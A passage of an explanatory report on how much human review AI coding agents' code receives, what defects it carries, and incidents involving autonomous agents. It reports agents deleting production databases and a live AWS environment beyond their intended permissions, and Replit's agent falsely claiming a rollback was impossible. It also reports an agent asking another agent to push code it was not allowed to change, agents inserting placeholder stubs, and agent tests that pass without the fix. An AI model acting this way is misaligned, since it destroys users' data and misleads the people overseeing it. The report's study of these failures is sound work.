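The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking the human share within months of the announcement.

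People also commented less. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. These are the same shares as counts, for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
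| Commented on by a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

The counts are approximate because they are based on the assumption that the starting shares apply to early 2025. Human reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold.

He and colleagues report that the load per reviewer doubled. They appear to have divided all pull requests by the number of reviewers. If we count only the pull requests that people reviewed, the load grew by a factor of about 1.6.

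The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout the period, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this pattern if reviewers have a fixed amount of time for careful reviews and approve the rest without reading them closely. But a reviewer can also read a change carefully and have nothing to add, and an AI reviewer may already have pointed out the obvious problems.

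Careful human reviews also became slower. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests with human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company dealt with this by letting more pull requests bypass human reviewers, not by reviewing faster, and late in the period it introduced automatic approval for some of them.

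Pull requests labelled as AI-authored drew 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than other pull requests of the same size by the same author in the same month. They needed no more rounds of revision, so the extra comments and time are weak evidence that the code was worse. Reviewers may have had more questions about code that the author had not written by hand.

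### What reverts can miss

Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. If the new process had let through a lot of obviously broken code, reverts should have become more common, so He and colleagues reasonably conclude that quality did not drop suddenly.

Failures can increase even when reverts remain a stable share of pull requests. At April 2026 usage, AI multiplied the number of reverts per developer by 1.4 and the number of all pull requests by 1.8. A team that used to make 1,000 changes, including 20 reverts, would now make 1,800, including 28 reverts. The share falls from 2% to about 1.6%, but the team has to undo eight more changes, and its customers may notice eight more failures.

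After adjustment, AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts. This measures how often AI-labelled pull requests undo earlier changes, so it doesn't show that AI-labelled code is reverted less often. A developer can undo an agent's faulty change on GitHub with a few clicks, and the resulting pull request would probably have no AI label.

The study also checks for defects that developers repaired with a new fix instead of a revert. Within a week of merging an AI-labelled pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so the increase in bug fixes seems to reflect more activity overall rather than more defects.

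That check covers only fixes by the same author within 14 days. In the tasks that Patel and colleagues collected, the median defect went unfixed for 88 days. The AI-labelled share of pull requests reached 90% only at the end of the period, so much of the AI-written code had been in use for just a few weeks when the records ended. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, more than any other kind of work. The researchers could not tell whether these fixes repaired old defects or new ones made by AI.

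Agents also took over much of the reviewing at the same time as they began writing more of the code. The records don't include what the AI reviewers found or missed, so it is unclear whether they caught extra mistakes that the coding agents made or whether there were few extra mistakes to catch.

He and his colleagues regard the company as a favourable case and their estimates of the gain as an upper bound. The company was enthusiastic about AI, put no limit on spending and had many new repositories. A company with older code and a tighter budget should expect a smaller increase in output. It might also put less strain on its reviewers, since much of the trouble here came from the volume of new code.

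### Comments that developers resolve

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), written partly by employees of the appliance maker Beko, examined an AI reviewer deployed before agents wrote most of the code. The tool, based on the open-source Qodo PR Agent, reviewed 1,568 of the 4,335 pull requests from three projects.

Developers labelled 73.8% of the tool's comments as resolved, and most survey respondents reported a minor improvement in code quality. Like other counts of comments that developers act on, this figure doesn't measure how many comments were correct or how many bugs the tool missed.

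The AI developers' own figures can also miss errors that engineers don't mark. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of its review agent's findings as incorrect. If they marked every wrong finding, more than 99% of the findings would be correct. If they marked only one wrong finding in ten, up to 10% of the findings could be wrong. The true share is probably higher than 1%, because marking a finding takes more effort than ignoring it.

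OpenAI trained its reviewer to favour precision over recall so that developers would keep trusting it, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025). This is sensible for a tool that assists human reviewers but more worrying for one that replaces them, because leaving out uncertain findings lets more defects through. The tool was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day outside OpenAI. GitHub has reported 60 million reviews by Copilot, according to *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026). These figures show that many teams use AI review, but they don't measure its accuracy.

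### What Anthropic's reviewer caught

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding agents, and outsiders can't check the records behind the figures the companies publish about their own code. Still, their engineers have early access to the newest models, so the figures give some idea of what heavy use looks like.

Anthropic runs its review agent on nearly every pull request. The share of pull requests that got substantive review comments rose from 16% before it did so to 54% by March 2026. Anthropic doesn't say who wrote these comments, but most of the increase presumably comes from the agent. The company studied by He and colleagues might also have reported an improvement by this measure, even though the share of its pull requests with written human comments fell by almost half.

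The agent reported at least one problem in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 findings. In those with fewer than 50 changed lines, it reported a problem in 31%, with an average of 0.5 findings. Per 1,000 changed lines, that is fewer than 7.5 findings in the large pull requests and more than 10 in the small ones. Large changes may contain more repetitive code with little to criticise, but the agent may also miss more problems in them, as the agents in CRBugBench did.

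In one example from Anthropic, an engineer made a routine-looking one-line change to a production service, and the review agent warned that it would break the service's login checks. The engineer fixed the problem before the merge and said afterwards that they would not have noticed it on their own.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company ran its automated review retrospectively on the changes behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. The review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs responsible. All of these bugs had passed the checks used at the time, so catching even a third is a real gain for a company that adds an agent to its existing reviewers.

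The other two thirds of the bugs would still have reached customers. On CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that had escaped human review. Anthropic's figure may be lower than this because it used an older model, or because bugs that cause incidents are harder to spot than average. Anthropic doesn't say how many bugs it examined, how it decided that a comment matched a bug, or how many false alarms the agent raised. To prevent an incident, an engineer would also have had to believe the agent's warning and act on it.

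### How much of the code AI writes

In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code. Anthropic's figure for May is more than 80%. These two figures don't show whether the share rose or fell, because the May figure counts only lines merged into the main codebase that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also given estimates of 90% or more, which include scripts and experiments.

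AI's share of lines can differ greatly from its share of pull requests. If an agent writes one pull request of 1,000 lines and people write nine of 10 lines each, AI has written 92% of the lines but only 10% of the pull requests. The figure of about 90% at the company that He and colleagues studied is a share of pull requests, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's. Neither figure measures how closely a person directed the agent.

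Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to a summary of a company talk, OpenAI engineers who use its Codex agent merge about 70% more pull requests. More than 92% of the technical staff had adopted Codex. If the comparison is with the few non-users, the difference may mostly reflect the kind of work the non-users do.

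OpenAI has also described an experiment in which a team spent five months building an internal product with no manually written code, according to a post quoted on the forum Hacker News. This shows that a team can build a product without writing code by hand, but people may still have planned, tested and corrected most of the code.

### How often people step in

How often an agent needs help matters more for autonomous merging than the share of code that AI writes. OpenAI reports that, over six months of 2026, its agents needed human help at least once in more than half of the successful research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

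In the best month that OpenAI reported, agents completed 35% of such tasks. If half of those successes had needed help, the agents would have completed about 17% of the tasks alone. An intervention may be only a small clarification, so the agents would not necessarily have produced faulty work in all the other cases. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out sessions where the result was unclear.

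Anthropic reports a much higher success rate. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic's definition of success is stricter in one way, because a session counts as a success only if the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections.

But the judge was another Claude model, and models can rate code from their own family too highly. The judge also can't detect defects that appear weeks later. Anthropic's tasks differ from OpenAI's, so the gap between 76% and 35% doesn't measure which company's agent is better. The increase over six months is more convincing than the level, provided the judge's standard stayed the same and engineers did not start handing over easier tasks.

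### Approvals without a person

In March 2026, Anthropic described approval as a human decision. A later article by Clinton, its deputy head of information security, *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, suggests that this has changed for some of the company's own code. Clinton writes that human engineers own the final approval, but also that the company reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code" and logs every automated approval. These statements are consistent only if "final approval" means responsibility for the result rather than a person accepting each change.

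Anthropic divides its code by risk, and some entire codebases still require strict human approval. Several review agents with different specialties check each pull request. A new agent starts in "shadow mode", in which it posts comments for people to approve until they trust it. The security team tests the agents by trying to slip harmful changes past them.

Clinton's claim that these specialised agents do not share biases and blind spots is too strong if they all run on Claude models. A narrow assignment can make one agent look at something that another would skip, but repeated reviews by one model tend to miss many of the same bugs.

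A human review step also stopped at least one agent from exceeding its role. After a model upgrade, an agent that investigates incidents asked another Claude agent over Slack to push a code fix, because it had no permission to change code itself. Clinton concludes that companies should limit what agents can access, including other agents, and not rely on instructions.

Clinton reports that Intercom, which makes customer-service software, automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Intercom doubled its deployments while downtime from faulty code changes fell 35%, so downtime per deployment fell by about two thirds. This is encouraging, but people still approved the other 81% of pull requests, and Intercom may have picked the safest changes for automatic approval. The figures also don't show what else it did to reduce downtime.

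Anthropic's staff check a sample of the automated approvals, with riskier changes more likely to be included. If the company published how many defects they find, outsiders could estimate how many its agents let through, after correcting for the extra risky changes in the sample. Suppose the staff check 10% of high-risk approvals and 1% of low-risk ones, and find two defects in each group. The best estimate would be that the agents let through 20 defects in high-risk changes and 200 in low-risk ones.

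## Records from public repositories

Anyone can read a public project's pull requests on GitHub, the comments on them and every later change to the code, whereas companies choose which of their own records to publish. Researchers have used the GitHub records to measure how often people review agents' code and how often that code needs fixing later, but they first have to work out which code agents wrote.

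### How researchers identify agents' code

Many agents leave traces. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for three kinds in the public code of AI developers:

- a label in a commit, such as "Generated with Claude Code" or an agent's email address listed as co-author
- a pull request opened from an agent's own account, such as Devin's
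- a branch (a separate line of work in git) whose name starts with a prefix such as `codex/` or `claude/`

Branch names are the least reliable of these. The researchers sampled pull requests that only the branch name had marked as AI-written and looked for further evidence of an agent. They found it for 95% of the `codex/` branches but only 42% of the `claude/` branches. The remaining `claude/` branches may still contain an agent's work, because a person can continue a branch that an agent started.

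Other agent-written code leaves no trace. OpenAI's Codex command-line tool adds no label by default, and many projects combine all the commits of a pull request into one when they merge it, which can erase the labels. Researchers usually count anything without a trace as human-written. Bodkin and colleagues found traces in 17% of the pull requests from the second quarter of 2026 and treat this as a minimum.

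Unlabelled agent code makes agents and people look more alike than they are. Suppose people review 60% of agents' pull requests and 80% of their colleagues', but agents wrote a quarter of the pull requests labelled human. The measured review rate for the human group would then be 75%, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 15. This assumes that people review unlabelled agent code as often as labelled agent code, which nobody can check from public records.

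### How many pull requests get no human review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest review rates. It covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests, all from August 2025 or earlier, in projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users). Of these, 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from AI agents. A person visibly took part in the remaining 16%, but more than a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent rather than review.

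The study probably misses a lot of human review because it counts a pull request as unreviewed if nobody commented on it, even if a maintainer read the code and approved it. It also includes pull requests that nobody merged.

When Duma and colleagues compared agents and people within the same projects, 29% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of people's, and a person visibly took part in about 30% of both. Only 9,616 of the agents' pull requests came from these shared projects, and of the rest, 74% had no recorded review. The overall figure of 61% therefore depends heavily on which projects used agents, and it is poor evidence that maintainers treat an agent's code more casually than a colleague's.

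*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 repositories until February 2026 and counted only merged pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review, which fits the high figure from Duma and colleagues. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the share for people's pull requests, which stayed at about 14%.

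The 12% is the share of unreviewed pull requests across all projects combined, so large projects dominate it. The researchers also calculated each project's rate and averaged those rates over the whole period. By this method, projects merged 34.5% of their agents' pull requests and 30.5% of people's without human review. In the median project, the rate was close to zero in every month.

All three results can be true at once. Suppose ten projects merge these agent-written pull requests in a month:

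| Projects | Merged by each | Unreviewed in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 large project | 900 | 90 |
| 6 small projects | 10 | 0 |
| 3 small projects | 10 | 10 |

Pooling gives 120 unreviewed pull requests out of 990, or 12%. Averaging the ten projects' rates gives

$$\frac{10\% + 6 \times 0\% + 3 \times 100\%}{10} = 31\%$$

and the median is 0%. The pooled rate is the right one for estimating how much unreviewed agent code enters public software. The average is better for judging how common it is for projects to skip review. In the real data, the average is also higher because it includes the early months, when most agents' pull requests went unreviewed.

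Maintainers seem to have become more careful. The share of projects that merged all their agents' pull requests without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026, so the change was not confined to a few large projects. Some of this fall could have happened without any change in care, if projects were receiving more agent-written pull requests each month. A project that skips review at random 30% of the time has a 30% chance of merging everything unreviewed in a month with one such pull request, but only a 0.2% chance in a month with five.

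Merges also became slower, which fits with more review. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026, while the median for a person's pull request rose from about five hours to eight. Projects that skipped some reviews seem to have considered the risk, since they skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

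Reviewers could check nearly every pull request in a project and still read each one less closely than before. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and others in which individual reviewers of agents' code approved more and commented less over time.

### Review in AI research projects

Bodkin and colleagues used a stricter definition of review. A merged pull request counted only if a person other than its author had submitted a formal review within eight weeks. Their data cover 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations. These are the shares with a human review in June 2026:

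| Pull requests | Pooled | Average of projects, weighted by contributors |
|---|---|---|
| With traces of AI | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| Without traces of AI | 78.8% | 78.2% |
| From very high-volume accounts | 19.8% | 43.9% |

AI-written code gets less review in the pooled figures, by 7.6 points, but this gap disappears when projects with more regular contributors get more weight. The gap probably comes from projects that merge a lot of AI-written code but have few people to review it.

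The third row covers 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. Bodkin and colleagues selected them by volume alone, so some may run ordinary scripts rather than AI agents. These accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from about 5% in early 2024 to 15% in the second quarter of 2026. If we add up the monthly counts for all three groups, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026, even though it hardly changed for ordinary pull requests without traces of AI.

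Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line. For pull requests without traces of AI, the rate in June 2026 was 46% of the early 2024 level, and for those with traces it was 36% of that level. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers pay less attention, but larger pull requests explain much of the decline. The team's counts imply that reviewers left about 1.45 comments on each reviewed pull request in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, with or without traces of AI. Comments per pull request thus fell by about a quarter, while the amount of code in each pull request grew by well over half.

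### Whether the person who ran the agent counts as a reviewer

Many of the people who examine an agent's pull request are the ones who asked for it. Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged pull requests by who took part in the discussion, again averaging over projects:

| Human participants | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
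| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent is counted as the author and the person who ran it as an independent reviewer, 65.5% of agents' pull requests had an independent review, compared with 48% of people's. The agents' figure drops to 25.4% if the agent is counted as a tool, because that person is then checking their own work.

The lower figure is more relevant to a company that relies on human approval to catch mistakes. A developer who forgot about refunds when asking for the discount fix will probably forget about them again when reviewing the code. GitHub takes the same view and does not count a developer's approval of a change that the developer asked Copilot to make.

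Even a comment from another person's account may be written by AI. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at 283 agent-written pull requests in crewAI, which makes software for building agents. On 220 of them, a maintainer's account had posted a comment that began with a statement that a crew of AI agents had made the review. On 162 of those 220, nobody but the pull request's author had posted anything else. A study that identifies people by their accounts would count all of these comments as human reviews.

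### What happens to the code after merging

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. For every line that a person or an agent added, they checked whether a later commit changed or removed it. They sorted those commits by purpose, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. They also ran automated scans on each commit for insecure code and for outside libraries with known vulnerabilities.

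The table shows the rates for agents' code divided by the rates for people's code. A ratio of 1 means no difference:

| | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Line later changed or removed for any reason | 1.11 | 0.85 to 1.45 |
| Line later changed or removed in a fix | 1.49 | 1.05 to 2.12 |
| Security warnings per line changed | 1.14 | 1.08 to 1.21 |
| Serious security warnings per line changed | 1.51 | 1.33 to 1.70 |
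| Vulnerable libraries per line changed | 1.10 | 1.06 to 1.15 |

So developers and agents reworked agents' code about as often as people's overall, but more of the rework on agents' code fixed bugs. A second statistical method gives a difference in fixes of 46% instead of 49%. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed or removed only 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

These figures count possible defects, not confirmed ones. A bug fix often changes lines that were correct, and a scanner may warn about code that no attacker could exploit. The method, like the bug-tracing algorithm SZZ, can also attribute a defect to the wrong author when a change leaves code in another file out of date. Xia and Miller allowed for differences between projects and types of file, but not for how hard each task was.

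Agents made nearly half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines, and people made the rest. Some of the extra fixing may therefore happen because an agent can repair its own code with little effort, perhaps minutes after the merge. When agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a human commit in the following month was a fix were 8.6% higher. If 20% of human commits had been fixes, that would raise the share to about 21.4%.

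Xia and Miller also found that agents' code needed more rework relative to people's in projects that skip more reviews. The ratio of the agents' rework rate to people's was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of merged pull requests that had no review. This is only weak evidence that review prevents rework. The confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 12%, and the outcome includes all rework, not just fixes. The researchers chose this factor and five others after exploring the data, and the six together explain only 6% of the variation between projects.

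The 182 projects are also unusual because Xia and Miller started with 2,860 and dropped most of them for lacking sustained use of agents. A project that tried an agent, disliked the results and stopped would not be in the study.

### Performance fixes that maintainers merged

Fixes described as making a program faster or less wasteful are a good way to test whether merged fixes work as claimed, because other people can measure the gain. Qi and colleagues collected 1,262 such fixes by six coding agents, from data that end in October 2025. They ran the code before and after 30 of the fixes that maintainers had merged, testing each with three sizes of workload.

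Of the 30 pull requests, 18 met the study's criterion for a real gain. Three produced a smaller improvement than claimed, six produced a gain below 5% or none, and three made the program slower.

Some results depended on the workload. A fix to the Java library java-util replaced a simple search through a list of keys with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range left to search. The new code was 9% slower with four keys, the number used in the pull request, but 4.8 times as fast with 600.

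Fourteen of the 30 fixes changed what the program does in ways their descriptions didn't mention. In ten of these, the new code failed or returned a different result on inputs the function was supposed to handle. The binary search in java-util could miss a key if the keys had been added in descending order, a bug the project later repaired. Another project's limit on how often each client could send requests stopped working properly once more than 1,024 clients were active.

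Qi and colleagues chose the small sample of 30 fixes by hand. They needed code they could build and run in isolation, which favours small fixes whose gains easily vanish. Even if the sample had been random, the true share of fixes with no gain could be from about 17% to 48%. They did not rerun any fixes written by people, so the results don't show whether agents are worse than people at this.

They also reran 23 rejected fixes and reproduced the claimed gain in only 6. The researchers selected and tested the two groups differently, so these results don't show that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad ones. For most of the rejected fixes, an AI agent had to invent the workload.

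Whether maintainers accept a change seems to depend a good deal on who submits it. Maintainers accepted 33% of these performance fixes in projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests, and 84% in projects that had merged more than 90%. In one crewAI case, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some results. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days. Four weeks later a developer proposed deleting the same two lines, a colleague approved it within seven minutes, and the developer merged it.

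### Tests that pass with and without the fix

All 30 merged fixes came with new or changed tests. Qi and colleagues ran those tests on the code from before each fix. The tests could run for 28 of the fixes, and for 17 of those 28, every test passed.

In those 17 cases, the tests would have passed even if the agent had changed nothing, so passing them gives a reviewer no evidence that the fix works.

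The 17 sets of tests weren't necessarily badly written. A performance fix should leave a program's results unchanged, so a test of those results should pass on the old code too. Such tests can show that the fix hasn't broken the cases they cover, but the unmentioned changes in 14 of the 30 fixes show how many cases were left out.

Tests that do measure speed can be too lenient to catch large slowdowns. One fix to the build tool Rsbuild added a test that requires a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code already did this in about 0.04 milliseconds, so the function could become 2,000 times slower and still pass.

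A new test that fails on the old code doesn't necessarily show that the fix makes anything faster, because the test will also fail there if it calls a function that the fix added. Of the 30 fixes, only two had tests that failed on the old code because of its performance. A company could have its servers run an agent's new tests on the old code automatically, but a reviewer would still need to check why they fail.

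Agents report performance measurements about as often as people do. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,130 performance pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people, submitted up to June 2026. Projects merged 54.4% of the agents' pull requests and 73.3% of the people's. In both groups, more than 80% described some kind of validation, but only roughly 42% reported a performance figure that a reviewer could check.

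### Why company code may differ

Trends in public projects can differ from those inside a company. Human review of agents' pull requests became more common in the repositories that Agarwal and colleagues followed, but at the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of all pull requests that a human reviewed fell by 21 percentage points. A public project with a single maintainer has nobody else to ask for a review. A company can require review by a second person, but it can also set output targets that leave reviewers less time.

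Merge rates carry over even less well to companies, because public projects receive agents' pull requests from strangers. Qi and colleagues found 47 performance fixes from accounts with no previous connection to the project, and maintainers rejected 94% of them. Inside a company, the reviewer usually already knows the work of the developer who runs the agent.

Public records also contain little information about the damage bugs cause. They may show that someone changed a line in a bug fix six months after the merge, but rarely how many customers the bug affected or what it cost. A one-line repair looks similar whether it corrects a typing error in a message or ends an outage in a payment system. The code that runs a company's payments and customer accounts is mostly private, so these studies include little of the code for which human approval matters most.

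Companies have better data for some of these questions. They can log which changes an agent wrote instead of guessing from branch names, and they know which changes caused incidents. A company could track its own code line by line, as Xia and Miller did, and link each fix to its incident records. It could then compare the cost of defects in changes that people approved with the cost of defects in changes merged automatically, as long as the changes were of similar risk.

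## Reported failures and successes of autonomous agents

Few companies publish their incident records, so outsiders mostly learn of an agent's mistakes from a customer's post or from a journalist who has obtained an internal document. Several of the best-known accidents involved no faulty code.

In the online shop, a wrong discount condition is a code error, and a reviewer can find it in the diff. If an agent deletes the shop's live order database while testing the discount fix, the cause is a permission error, because the agent's password let it do something nobody meant it to do. The deletion happens as soon as the agent runs the command, so there is no pull request to review.

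### Replit's agent and the live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was building software with Replit's coding agent in a 12-day experiment, NDTV reports. The agent was working on a development version of the program but could also change the production database, which held the live data. It deleted the production database even though Lemkin had announced a code freeze and, according to SFist (2025), had told it to always show proposed changes before making them.

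Both safeguards seem to have been instructions to the agent that the software did not enforce. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked, according to his posts in LatestLY. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but models generate such explanations when asked, and this one is no more reliable than the claim about the rollback.

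Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered the user a refund. Fortune (2025) reports that he also announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases is probably the most valuable change, because it protects live data even if the agent ignores its instructions.

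### The Kiro outage at AWS

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem in a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times's sources, as reported by The Standard. Kiro normally requests authorisation before acting, but Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and employees said the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the person using them.

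The engineers did not need a second person's approval, a check AWS would normally require, according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a copy of the Financial Times report. The interruption lasted 13 hours and affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of two regions in mainland China. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption.

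Amazon blames a misconfigured role and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The misconfigured role explains why the agent could delete the environment, but not why it took such a drastic step to fix a problem. A person with the same permissions could also have deleted it, but might have been much less likely to. The Decoder reports that Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Amazon's post on the outage gives no figures that would show whether this is true.

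Amazon denies that AI caused the outage, but it responded by requiring human peer review for production access.

### Wrong advice at Amazon's shop

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't complete purchases. Amazon attributed the outage to a faulty deployment of code. A briefing note for an engineering meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

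Amazon, however, says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code (Fortune, 2026). In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If this is right, the agent needed no permission to change anything, because the engineer carried out its advice, and the check that failed was the engineer's own judgment. It is unclear whether this incident was the six-hour outage.

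Whether Amazon changed its approval rules is also in dispute. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a copy of another Financial Times report, describes a new rule requiring a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon told Fortune that it had introduced no new approval requirements, so the case is poor evidence that a large company tightened human approval because of AI-written code.

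### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with its login details during a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent found a long-lived access token for Railway, the company's cloud provider, on the computer's disk. The token also worked for the live system.

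The agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the production database, and a single request wiped it in nine seconds. When the company's founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

Railway's API carried out deletions immediately, without confirmation, although customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to reverse the decision. Jacobs explains in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the agent also deleted the backups because they were on the same volume.

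Rental companies lost reservations, and some could not find records for customers who had come to pick up cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, although early reports described months of data as permanently lost.

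Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that the interface had always carried out any request with a valid token because customers' automated scripts relied on that. Railway now keeps deleted data for 48 hours no matter how the customer deletes it, which also protects customers from their own mistakes.

Newer models can make the same kind of mistake. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test database and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. Antipov presents the incident as a lesson about unrestricted permissions.

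### Bun's port from Zig to Rust

The largest well-documented success is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from Zig to Rust. Zig programmers have to release memory themselves, and many of Bun's bugs were memory leaks or crashes caused by mistakes in doing so. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he had agents translate all 535,496 lines in 11 days. He created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in making Anthropic's models look good.

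The task was to translate the code as literally as possible and keep its behaviour the same. Up to 64 instances of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 could write and commit code on a separate branch, but Sumner decided when to merge it. One instance wrote each piece, two others looked for faults in the diff, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers caught, for example, code that would have freed the same memory twice.

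At first none of the new code worked. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then the failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after every test passed on all six platforms. Using the models cost about $165,000 at public prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

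Sumner supervised the agents during those 11 days, spending most of the time reading their output. Beforehand, he had spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude. Early on, some agents ran git commands that interfered with one another's work, and others substituted empty placeholders for functions that would not compile. Sumner changed the instructions after each problem. He also compared much of the new code with the old, but nobody seems to have read all million lines in the pull request.

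The result was unusually easy to check. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and examine the program from outside, so they work whichever language Bun is written in. On one platform, 60,624 tests made 1.39 million individual checks, and Sumner says the agents skipped or deleted none of the tests. For any input the tests didn't cover, the new program's output could be compared with the old program's. A faithful port keeps the old program's bugs too, so a port of the online shop would keep the refund bug. Most programming tasks require new behaviour, so there is no old program to compare with.

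The tests still missed things. By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Here is one of them in simplified form:

```rust
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected_index);
```

The line checks the result of `insert_stale`, which is also needed to add a file to the list that a development server reloads. In Zig, the equivalent line always runs, but Rust removes it from release builds, so the file was never added to the list. The error did not appear in debug builds, and a reviewer who compared the two lines would have seen a match.

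In another regression, which was easier to spot, an agent set a block size to 64 instead of 2,048 and left a comment that the number was a placeholder. The smaller size cut the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Kelley created Zig and has fallen out with Sumner, but the objection is fair. Passing the tests shows that the port behaves like the old program in the cases the tests cover, and most of the 19 regressions were outside those cases. The objection is weaker for memory errors, because Rust's compiler checks for them independently of the tests. However, the compiler checks less in blocks marked "unsafe", which contain about 4%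 of the new code.

Bun's team released the port as a stable version, *Bun 1.4* (2026), on 20 August, more than 15 weeks after the port began. Before that release, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and tested Bun's parsers with generated inputs to provoke crashes. Anthropic had already begun to ship the port inside Claude Code on 17 June, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy. An outside summary, *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), counts 36 security fixes in the week of the merge but does not say whether the port had introduced the flaws.

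Two weeks after the stable release, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) fixed 202 issues. At least eight were regressions in version 1.4.0, including one that made some web requests time out too early. Version 1.4.0 also added many features, so the port may not have caused the regressions. Prisma, an outside user that runs customers' programs on Bun, says the Rust version passed tests based on memory leaks and connection failures Prisma had experienced with the Zig version.

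### Which accidents code review could prevent

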